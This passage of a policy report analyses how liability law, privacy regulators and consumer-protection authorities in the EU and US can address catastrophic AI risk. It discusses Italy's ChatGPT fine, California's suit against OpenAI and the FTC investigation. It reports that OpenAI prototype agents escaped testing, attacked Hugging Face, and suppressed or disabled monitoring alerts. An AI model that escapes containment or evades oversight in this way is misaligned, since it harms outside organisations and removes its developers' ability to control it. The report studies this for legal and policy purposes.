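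But the Directive compensates people only for death, injury, damage to their property and the loss of personal data files. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that it does not cover money lost through an AI agent's mistakes. Companies cannot claim under it, and a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that it never put the product on the market or into service. Hugging Face therefore could not have used it against OpenAI for an attack led by an unreleased prototype.

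Each member state has to write the Directive into its own law. According to Januschewsky, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Until a country has written the Directive into its law, a victim there generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company.

A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have helped people and companies that sue for negligence. It would have let courts presume that a defendant's breach of its duty of care caused an AI system's harmful output, and order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The presumption would have added little in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI has admitted that its agents were responsible, but it would have been more useful if nobody knew whose agents had done the damage or why.

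The incidents of 2026 have revived the debate. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, talks with Brando Benifei about who should be responsible for harm during testing. Benifei sees gaps left by the withdrawn directive. In October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted them to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

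### American proposals for and against shields

American liability law is mostly state law, and some federal bills would change it in opposite directions. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from many civil suits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their products. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents explaining how its model works and its limits. The protection would not cover recklessness.

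The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would instead classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. Both bills lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

A liability shield limited to professional advice would have little direct effect on catastrophic risk, because it would not protect a developer whose agents attacked a stranger. A broader shield could remove the incentive that damages give companies to prevent accidents, even ones they could afford to pay for. Supporters of shields reply that fear of lawsuits can keep useful products, such as medical software, off the market.

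California has moved towards stricter liability in one respect. Under a law in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A victim may still have to prove that the company was negligent.

Strict liability gained support after the attack on Hugging Face. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Kahn warns that strict liability might not work and could restrict open-source development. A company that gives away a model's weights can't monitor how people use them or withdraw the copies, so it might stop publishing them if it had to pay for every misuse. That may be the right result for a model that could help cause a catastrophe, but the same rule could discourage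 companies from releasing much less dangerous models.

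## What has privacy and consumer-protection enforcement done for safety at frontier developers?

Privacy and consumer-protection authorities have made AI companies change what they tell users and which personal data they train on, but nobody can yet show that their enforcement has made dangerous models safer to build or test. Until 2026, their AI cases had little to do with catastrophic risk. After the attack on Hugging Face, officials in California and Washington began using ordinary consumer law to examine how developers test unreleased models.

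### Why these authorities often act first

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT four months after its release and more than two years before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect. It could act without an AI law because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to companies that offer services to people in the EU, whatever technology they use. American consumer law is just as general. In 2025 the California Attorney General's Office issued two legal advisories on AI and insisted that companies comply with existing state law, however quickly the technology develops.

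These authorities also employ investigators who can demand documents and testimony. They don't need an injured customer to start a case, which gives them an advantage over private plaintiffs when a dangerous test has hurt nobody.

Their cases mostly rely on one of two legal grounds. The first, under privacy law, is unlawful use of personal data. The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using people's data and to tell them about that use. The company must also keep the data secure and normally report a breach to the authority within 72 hours. An authority can order a company to stop using the data and, for the most serious violations, fine it up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

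These duties begin when a company collects the data, so they can apply while a model is still in training, before most product rules do. But the violation has to involve personal data. A model trained on published biology papers could learn to help design a pathogen without anyone's privacy being violated.

Consumer law lets regulators act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the rules that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. California's Unfair Competition Law also lets the state sue over any business practice that breaks another law. None of these tests requires a product to be on the market,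 so in principle they can apply to a laboratory experiment.

### Italy's case against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked the service there. The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April, on conditions that included a publicity campaign about how ChatGPT uses data, according to the Tribunale di Roma's (2026) judgment in the case. OpenAI restored the service by the end of April.

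Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that within weeks of the ban, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, a way for users to keep their data out of training, and an age check. These changes improved a product that hundreds of millions of people use, but they did not affect what the model could do or how OpenAI tested it. The ban mainly showed that a regulator could use an ordinary law to interrupt a leading AI service within days.

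The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reported that this was the first GDPR fine for generative AI. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained its models without identifying a legal basis, informed users poorly, lacked a system for checking ages, failed to notify the Garante of the March 2023 breach and never carried out the required publicity campaign. It ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

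OpenAI never had to pay the fine. In March 2025 the court suspended it on condition that the company provide a financial guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) points out that the court decided only that the wrong authority had imposed the fine, without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law.

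Under the GDPR, a company with a main base in one EU country generally deals with that country's authority on cross-border matters. OpenAI had no such base when it released ChatGPT, but in February 2024 the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as one. The Garante, which had opened its penalty proceedings three weeks earlier, argued that it could still punish completed violations and that the Irish authority should handle only continuing ones. The Tribunale di Roma ruled that the Garante had to transfer any case without a final decision to Ireland. It relied on an opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national authorities, particularly the Board's remark that the problem "mainly" concerned continuing violations. The court reasoned that "mainly" did not exclude completed ones.

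*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, argues that this reasoning is unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap for ChatGPT's launch period. By March 2026 no other European authority had published a final decision about that period. The Garante had not yet decided whether to appeal.

The failure to report the breach is the violation in the Italian decision most closely connected to catastrophic risk. A developer used to reporting security failures to a regulator within three days may also be quicker to report an escaped agent. But the GDPR's reporting duty covers only breaches of personal data, and the court's ruling removed whatever deterrent the fine had provided.

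### DeepSeek, Meta and X

In January 2025 the Garante ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company replied that EU law did not apply to it. The ban was still in place in March 2026, and Cross-Border Data Forum describes the service as effectively excluded from the Italian market. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in February 2025 at the privacy authority's request, and restored them in April after changing its privacy policy.

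However, DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models. Anyone in Italy can download them and run a private copy that sends no data to China, so the order does not affect that copy. Someone planning an attack would probably prefer a private copy to the official app, because DeepSeek cannot monitor or withdraw it.

Ireland's data protection authority has intervened during training. In June 2024, after discussions with the authority, Meta paused its plan to train language models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and measures to remove identifying details and filter the model's output. In August 2024, the authority asked a court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

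Both companies could still train on other data, and removing Facebook posts from a training set does little to reduce a model's knowledge of viruses or computer security. The cases matter more as evidence that an authority can act before a model is finished and get a company to agree within weeks.

The Meta case also led the European Data Protection Board to issue an opinion in December 2024 on AI and personal data. According to the opinion, a model trained on personal data does not automatically count as anonymous. If someone could extract personal data from a model's weights, the GDPR's security duty would apply to the weights, and an authority might order the developer to protect the weights better against theft. Such an order would directly reduce catastrophic risk, but so far it is only a possible use of the law.

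| Action | What the company did or had to do | Did it affect anything that matters for catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Italy against ChatGPT, 2023 | Added a privacy notice, a training opt-out and an age check | No |
| Italy against ChatGPT, 2024 | Pay €15 million and run a publicity campaign, until the court annulled both | Only the finding on breach reporting, which has no legal effect now |
| Italy against DeepSeek, 2025 | Stop processing Italian users' data | No, because the weights are still available |
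| Ireland and Meta, 2024–25 | Paused training on public posts and added safeguards for personal data | Not the model's dangerous knowledge |
| Ireland against X, 2024 | Stopped training on Europeans' public posts | Not the model's dangerous knowledge |
| Italy against Character.AI, 2026 | Pay €158,000 | No |

Italy's data protection authority fined Character.AI in July 2026 for poor privacy notices, weak protection of minors and a late data protection impact assessment, according to Radiocor's *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI* (2026).

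### California's complaint against OpenAI

California's case is the first of these to focus on loss of control. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, on 16 November. The suit makes claims under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which concerns danger to the community as a whole.

The deception part of the case compares what OpenAI promised with what it did. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured customers and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. Bonta calls these statements misleading for several reasons:

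- OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during training and experiments, although it knew that the models could behave deceptively and destructively.
- The test environment was flawed, and nobody supervised it properly.
- OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its security could not contain the models.
- In the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

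California courts ask whether a statement is likely to deceive the public, so Bonta does not have to find a customer who subscribed to ChatGPT because of OpenAI's testing policy. However, a court would probably treat a general claim to care about safety as too vague to be deceptive, while it can check a claim of constant oversight against the company's logs.

Bonta also rejects the popular idea of a "rogue" AI and calls the attack entirely foreseeable. Legally, this makes the attack the result of a management decision instead of bad luck. The complaint connects that decision to catastrophic risk by quoting current and former OpenAI employees who fear a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. It also warns about developers using models to build their successors.

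Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which admitted to investigators that it had lost control more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also cites two recent OpenAI publications, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). In October, the company disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

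Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and gave only general descriptions of selected incidents.

OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out. It also told Boone that it had created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards. Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). No court has ruled on the claims.

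The state is seeking orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also wants civil penalties, repayment of money OpenAI obtained improperly, and any profits from the alleged violations. Xinhua's report mentions no request for an outside monitor or the deletion of a model.

Bonta already had some influence over OpenAI's safety practices through charity law, because OpenAI began as a charity and needed his office's agreement to restructure in 2025. The California Attorney General's Office (2025), in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, announced concessions to ensure that charitable assets served their purpose and that safety would be a priority. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, describes a binding agreement that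 includes an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. That condition is more relevant to dangerous capabilities than any of the privacy remedies in Europe. But it did not prevent the July attack, and a state could not impose it the same way on a developer that had never been a charity.

At least eight other states had sued OpenAI under consumer law by mid-November, alleging among other things that ChatGPT hurts children and gives dangerous medical advice. Smalley notes that Florida's suit, filed in June, also names Sam Altman as a defendant. These cases concern conversations with customers, so a victory could leave OpenAI's testing unchanged.

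### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had opened the investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). An official told Reuters that the attack on Hugging Face made the investigation more urgent but did not prompt it, because FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson already had concerns about the companies (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Reuters calls the investigation the first official American regulatory action on rogue AI agents.

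The same official said the FTC would also demand information from METR, the research group that reviewed the attack and Anthropic's risk reports. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) calls METR a "prominent safety watchdog", so its inclusion surprised people who thought the investigation was about developers. A demand for information is not an accusation, and METR may be able to tell the FTC whether several companies' public statements match the confidential evidence it has seen there.

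On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to an unnamed source quoted by Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The demands cover security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Investigators can compare the two sets of documents to find promises the companies did not keep. The FTC plans to use its legal powers to question executives and to send demands to outside AI organisations later.

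The FTC could bring an unfairness case even if a developer had made no promises, but a case over the risk of a rare disaster might fail. The law covers practices "likely to cause" substantial injury. In its case against LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory that had exposed the records of about 9,300 people, the FTC argued that a small chance of a large injury could be enough. A federal appeals court doubted this in a preliminary ruling in 2016, because it did not think "likely" could describe something improbable. If other courts agreed, the FTC could more easily act against repeated break-ins by escaped AI agents than against a 1 per cent chance of a pandemic.

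The investigation also depends on politics. President Trump has called fears about AI a hoax but has said the government can use existing laws against AI companies for any harm they cause. FTC chairman Ferguson co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which announced in October that AI companies must immediately report incidents and fix their causes. Being this close to the White House may get him help from other agencies, but he could also come under pressure to drop a case when the President's priorities change.

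On 29 September, the day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, AI executives met Trump and agreed to establish voluntary standards. Consumer law could make these standards matter more, because the FTC can treat it as deception when a company publicly promises to follow a standard and then ignores it.

The California and FTC cases are still open, so their effect on safety is unproven. OpenAI has improved its safeguards, but the timing makes it hard to credit the authorities. The company said in its 26 August report that it was already isolating its test environments better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. Bonta announced his investigation in September, and the FTC had not yet confirmed its own. Fear of enforcement may have influenced OpenAI in August, but so may embarrassment, worried customers, or the fact that its agents had broken into its own systems.

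### What a court or agency could order

An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, is probably the most useful remedy. A judge could forbid OpenAI from testing a model without safeguards on any system connected to the internet, require staff to review alerts within an hour, and require the company to stop a test when agents leave their environment. These rules would take effect before a disaster and would not depend on whether the company could pay for the damage.

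However, the order has to be specific. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a reasonable data-security programme, but an appeals court threw out the order in 2018 because its requirements were too vague. An instruction to test models "safely" could fail for the same reason, while a detailed technical rule might be out of date within a year. An injunction also binds only the defendant, so OpenAI's competitors could continue as before.

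A court or agency can appoint an outside monitor, or make a company hire one, to check that the company complies with an order. This would give someone regular access to unreleased models, which neither SB 53 nor consumer law otherwise guarantees. But experience with privacy monitors is discouraging. In 2012 the FTC required Facebook to have an outside firm assess its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC found the programme effective for 2015 to 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed millions of users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated the 2012 order.

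The FTC has also made companies delete models. In 2021 it required the photo-storage company Everalbum to destroy facial recognition models trained on users' pictures, after accusing it of misleading people about the technology and keeping pictures from closed accounts. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete facial recognition algorithms built from shoppers' images and to stop using the technology for surveillance for five years. The FTC had alleged that false matches led staff to accuse innocent people. European authorities may have a similar power, since the European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion allows for deleting a whole model where that is proportionate.

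Deleting a dangerous frontier model would prevent anyone from stealing it from the developer or restarting it. It would not recover copies that thieves or customers already had, and the developer could train another with the same data and methods. A judge would also need strong reasons to order deletion, because a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and thousands of businesses may rely on one already on sale. Deletion would also deprive researchers of evidence. OpenAI has encrypted the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, and investigators may still need it to find out why hundreds of its agents cooperated. Locking a model away under court supervision could prevent most of the danger while preserving the evidence.

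Civil penalties are easier to impose, but their size depends on how a court counts violations. California can ask for up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe at most $400,000 in total. If it counted one for each of a million Californians who saw a misleading assurance, the maximum would be $5 billion. The second method is plausible, since California won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson in a case about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

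The FTC usually cannot collect civil penalties for an unfair or deceptive practice unless the company has violated an order or a specific rule. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ended the agency's most common way of recovering money for consumers. A first FTC case against a frontier developer would therefore probably end in an order, with large penalties only if the company later broke it.

### Deception law and the company that promises most

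Suppose one developer promises to monitor every high-risk test and monitors 95 per cent of them, while a competitor promises nothing and monitors 20 per cent. The authorities could bring a deception case against only the first developer, although the second is more dangerous. Developers therefore have a reason to promise less, as they do with SB 53's safety frameworks.

Supporters of these cases can answer that consumer law covers more than deception. An authority could accuse the competitor that makes no promises of an unfair practice, and California's public nuisance claim does not depend on a promise either. A silent developer can also lose customers, because a bank or hospital that builds on a model may insist on written assurances about security.

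Lawmakers can also require companies to make promises. Early American privacy cases relied heavily on companies' own privacy policies, which gave cautious companies a reason not to publish one. Since 2004, California has required commercial websites that collect personal information from Californians to post a policy and follow it. SB 53 does much the same for frontier safety frameworks. Websites responded by writing long, vague policies that few people read, so the requirement works best if the law also specifies what companies must promise.

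### Whether enforcement discourages disclosure

Bonta's use of OpenAI's own publications creates a second problem, which is that a general counsel who reads the complaint may decide not to publish the company's next paper on supervising more capable models. Such research is useful to every developer, and the industry needs more of it to prevent loss of control. Evaluators face a similar but smaller risk. METR, for example, examines developers by agreement, and a developer may share less with it if the FTC can obtain the results.

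OpenAI admitted more to the state than it disclosed publicly, which supports both sides. Fear of lawsuits may have made the company secretive, but legal compulsion also produced information that voluntary disclosure had not. Secrecy did not protect OpenAI either, because Bonta made its alleged lack of openness part of the case.

Authorities could reduce the problem by stating in advance that they will not treat good-faith safety research as evidence of wrongdoing. They would still need to act on the failures that the research describes. Otherwise, a developer could avoid penalties for a careless test by publishing a report about it.

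### Generalists and technical evidence

The FTC and state attorneys general also deal with misleading advertising, mergers, scams and data breaches, and few of their lawyers have worked on a frontier model. They may therefore miss a weak safety test or demand a safeguard that does not work. Enforcement is also slow compared with AI development. Italy's Garante took about 19 months to follow its 2023 ban on ChatGPT with a fine, and by then OpenAI had released several newer models.

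California is trying to build the expertise it lacks. Bonta said in early 2026 that his office was "beefing up" its staff through a programme on AI oversight, accountability and regulation, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. Authorities can also hire expert witnesses and use a developer's internal documents to learn what its engineers thought of a test.

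This weakness matters more for some dangers than for others. The allegations about Hugging Face mainly concern isolation, monitoring and ignored alerts. The FTC has brought cases about poor data security for more than 20 years, so its lawyers know how to ask who saw a warning and what they did next. In a case about biological weapons, an agency would have to decide how much a model helps a novice and whether the developer's tests could have revealed it. Neither agency has comparable experience with those questions.

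## Who can bring a case when the victim is everyone, or nobody yet?

Usually only a public authority can bring such a case, because private people generally have to show an injury of their own. Nobody has that injury before a catastrophe, and a lawsuit afterwards comes too late to prevent it. Some areas of law allow a case before harm occurs, but in most of them an official or an approved organisation still decides whether to bring one.

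### Injury, cause and remedy

Most lawsuits enforce somebody's rights. To have standing, which is the right to bring a case, the person who sues must show that they have an injury, that the defendant caused it, and that a court could remedy it. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool may be able to show that they lost a job, that the faulty tool caused the loss, and that a court could order compensation or a fresh decision. The rules on standing limit courts to real disputes and leave general policy to elected governments.

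Some AI harms are spread too thinly for victims to sue individually. A pricing tool that overcharges 10 million people by $2 each costs them $20 million in total, but nobody hires a lawyer over $2. A class action can combine the claims, but only if customers find out they were overcharged.

Other harms fall on a shared institution. Propaganda that an AI system tailors to each voter can damage an election for everyone, including people who never saw it. It is hard for any one voter to show a loss that the others did not share.

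It is even harder to bring a case over a harm that has not happened yet. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a frontier model will cause a disaster that kills one in every thousand people in the world. The expected toll is about 80,000 deaths, but each person's chance of dying is only 1 in 100,000, and nobody has an injury to show a judge.

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm. If police use a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour, each person it treats unfairly suffers individual harm, and the sum of those harms is collective harm. Everyone, including people the system never scans, also has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and damage to that interest is societal harm. In these terms, the overcharging is a collective harm and the damage to the election is a societal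 one.

Smuha gives three reasons why individuals seldom challenge such practices. They may not know about the harm or be able to prove it, it may be too small to justify the cost of a case, or they may have consented in return for something they wanted. These reasons apply less well to catastrophic risk, where the harm would be enormous but has not happened. Smuha's proposed solution is still relevant because it includes a right to go to court without showing individual harm, which is borrowed from environmental law.

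### Claims for money and claims for an order

In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because a credit report from TransUnion linked his name to a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million.

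In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that most of the 8,185 people with misleading alerts in their credit files could not claim damages in federal court. TransUnion had sent reports containing the alerts to other businesses for 1,853 of them, which harmed their reputations. The alerts about the other 6,332 had stayed in the company's files, and the risk that they might be released was not enough to support a claim for damages.

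The opinion, as reproduced by FindLaw, compares two people who want to sue a factory for polluting land in Maine. One owns the land, and the other lives in Hawaii and has lost nothing. Even if Congress passed a law entitling both to damages, only the landowner could sue in federal court.

The Court treated requests for an injunction differently. A risk of future harm can justify one if it is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". Against a catastrophe, an injunction is more useful than damages because it can stop a dangerous test, whereas damages would compensate for a disaster that may never happen. But a 1 in 100,000 risk to each person would probably not qualify. Hugging Face would have a much stronger case because it has already suffered an attack, but it would still have to show that another was likely.

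These limits apply only in federal courts. The law firm BCLP notes in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* that people without an injury may take their cases to state courts with more lenient rules.

### What California allows

Until 2004, anyone could sue on behalf of the public under California's Unfair Competition Law. Voters then passed Proposition 64, and under *Business and Professions Code section 17204* a private plaintiff must now have suffered an injury and lost money or property. The Attorney General and local prosecutors do not have to meet this requirement.

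In *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), the state's supreme court later decided what counts as a loss. A customer had bought locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that contained some foreign parts, and the court held that people who would not have bought the locks without the label had lost money. By the same reasoning, someone who subscribed to ChatGPT because of OpenAI's assurances about safety testing might be able to sue, but someone who has never paid OpenAI and merely fears its next model could not.

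Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). People injured by a model keep any rights they already had, such as a claim for negligence. A customer who lost money could try to base an unfair-competition claim on a violation of the law, but it is uncertain whether courts would allow this.

### The suit to stop the Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which physicists smash particles together. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), they alleged that the collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. They also feared two other runaway reactions, one of which would turn the planet into an exotic form of matter called a strangelet.

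CERN, the European organisation that runs the collider, has legal immunity in Switzerland and France. Sancho and Wagner named it as a defendant, but their case depended on the argument that the American agencies that helped pay for the collider should first have written an environmental impact statement. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than 10 per cent of the construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council.

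Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that September because American involvement was too small to trigger the environmental law. She acknowledged that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" but suggested that it belonged in politics.

Wagner appealed and lost. The appeals court held in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) that he had failed every part of the test for standing. It found that his fear was speculative, that the American agencies would not cause any disaster, and that an order against them would not stop CERN, which had never been properly served with the lawsuit. By then the collider had been running for months, and no American judge had decided whether it was safe.

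A group of physicists, including two Nobel prize winners, had urged the court to dismiss the appeal. One of their arguments, according to the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed their brief, was that the plaintiffs had no injury particular to themselves. Taken to its limit, that argument would make the disasters that would kill the most people the hardest to challenge. The appeals court did not rely on it, and the Supreme Court has said in other cases that an injury can support a lawsuit even if many people share it, provided it is concrete.

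A case against an American frontier developer would avoid some of the problems Wagner faced. A court could give orders directly to the company running the tests. The fear is also less speculative, because agents have already escaped and attacked outsiders. It would still be hard to connect those break-ins to a much larger disaster.

### How a judge could weigh a tiny chance of total loss

Johnson (2009) asks in *The Black Hole Case* what a court should do if a case like Wagner's got past these obstacles. American courts rarely forbid conduct just for being careless, because the injury may never happen and police or regulators usually deal with dangerous behaviour first.

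There are exceptions. During the Second World War, a railway company in Kentucky asked a court to stop a coal mine from removing the underground pillars that held up a mountainside. The trial judge refused because a landslide would kill someone only if a train was passing at the time. The appeals court reversed the decision in 1946, writing that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

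No court could apply that sentence literally, because driving also gambles with human life. In the cost comparison that courts sometimes use for negligence, a defendant should take a precaution if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*:

*B* < *PL*.

Johnson shows that multiplying the probability of a loss by its size, *L*, breaks down when the loss is everything. If *L* is infinite, the expected loss is zero when the probability is zero, but infinite when the probability is one in a trillion. Physicists who say there is "no risk of any significance" could mean either probability.

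Using finite numbers does not help much. Judge Richard Posner had estimated the costs and benefits of an earlier collider in New York State, and Johnson repeated the calculation with slightly different guesses.

| | Posner's figures | Johnson's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the research | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Cost of building and running the collider | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
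| Chance of extinction over 10 years | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Loss if it happens | $500 trillion | $180 trillion |
| Expected loss | $0.5 billion | $0.18 billion |
| Net result | –$0.1 billion | +$1.1 billion |

Posner's estimate of the loss uses a value of only $50,000 per life, which he chose because people ask for very little money to accept very small risks. Johnson objects that a death is equally bad however likely it was beforehand. At $5 million per life, a more usual figure, the loss of the 6 billion people then alive would be $30 quadrillion. The expected loss would then be $30 billion, and the collider would look indefensible.

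Judges also cannot check the physics themselves. Johnson therefore wants them to examine the people and methods behind the safety claims:

- Is the underlying theory new or changing quickly?
- Could the scientists have made mistakes in their data or calculations?
- Does the organisation's culture discourage doubt?
- Do the people who call the project safe stand to gain from it?

CERN did badly on independence, since every author of the two main papers on the black hole risk had ties to the organisation. Johnson would let a judge make CERN hand over documents and make its staff answer questions under oath. Johnson thought a disaster very unlikely and took no position on whether a court should stop the collider.

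A weakness of this method is that people with a conflict of interest can still be right. CERN's physicists could point out that cosmic rays have struck the Earth for billions of years with more energy than the collider produces. A judge who looked mainly at the laboratory's culture might have stopped a safe experiment.

Johnson expected that courts might someday face similar cases about AI. The method probably suits frontier developers better than physicists, because no natural record, like that of cosmic rays, can show that an untested model is safe. Many of the known failures were also organisational, and a judge can examine those more easily than a model's dangerous capabilities.

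### Ways round the problem

Several legal routes do not require the victim to bring the case, or relax what the victim must show.

| Route | Who decides to act? | Must someone already have suffered harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Public nuisance | The attorney general or another public lawyer | No |
| Citizen suit | Affected residents or a group that represents them | No, but in federal court an injury must at least be imminent |
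| EU representative action | An approved body, such as a consumer organisation | Only for compensation |
| Complaint under Article 85 of the AI Act | Anyone can complain, but officials decide what happens next | No |
| Guardian for future people | An official or a court-appointed representative | It depends on the law that creates the post |

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community has a right to, such as a clear road or clean water. A government doesn't have to name a victim to ask a court to order whoever is responsible to remove the danger. A private person can usually sue only if the nuisance injures them in a way that differs from the harm to everyone else. The California Attorney General used this doctrine against OpenAI in the lawsuit over escaped agents.

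Public nuisance law has worked against a danger whose victims nobody could name in advance. Ten Californian cities and counties sued companies that had promoted lead paint for home interiors despite knowing it was poisonous. In 2017 an appeals court upheld an order for the companies to pay to remove the danger before it poisoned more children. The companies later settled for $305 million.

But public nuisance is a vague idea, and some judges distrust it. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because it thought such policy problems belonged to the legislature. Another court could say the same about AI testing. Most state attorneys general are elected, so they may ignore dangers that voters don't care about, or sue companies mainly for publicity.

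Citizen suits let private people decide whether to bring a case. Under the US Clean Water Act, someone affected by pollution can sue a factory that breaks its permit, but they must first give 60 days' notice. They cannot sue if the government is already pursuing the factory in court. Any penalties go to the Treasury, but successful plaintiffs can recover their legal costs.

The Supreme Court has accepted that avoiding a danger can sometimes count as an injury. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), it let people sue who had stopped swimming and fishing in a river because a plant was discharging mercury into it. A hospital that pays for extra security because of escaped AI agents might make a similar argument. But in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court held that people cannot create standing to sue by spending money to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending.

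A citizen suit also needs a clear rule to enforce. A water permit may limit how many kilograms of mercury a plant can discharge, and the plant has to report how much it discharges. A private plaintiff would find it much harder to prove that a developer broke a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards.

In the EU, approved organisations can bring representative actions for consumers when a company breaks any of a long list of laws, including the AI Act. To obtain an order, they don't have to prove that anyone lost money or that the company was careless. This removes the main obstacle in *TransUnion*, but only for consumers, so it doesn't help a business such as Hugging Face or cover an unreleased prototype, which has no customers.

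These organisations also have to pay for their cases and may lose them. In May 2025 a German consumer organisation asked a Cologne court to stop Meta from training AI on users' public posts. The court refused that month, and Meta went ahead. An organisation funded by members' fees may reasonably prefer cases about overcharging to an expensive case about loss of control over AI.

A complaint under Article 85 of the AI Act costs almost nothing to file. 高 reports that any person or organisation can use the AI Office's complaint tool to report suspected violations that fall under its exclusive jurisdiction. But the office can decline to open a case, and the Act has no equivalent of the GDPR right to take a privacy authority to court for ignoring a complaint. It is also unclear how far Article 85 covers models, because the Act gives a specific right to complain about model developers only to companies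 that build on their models.

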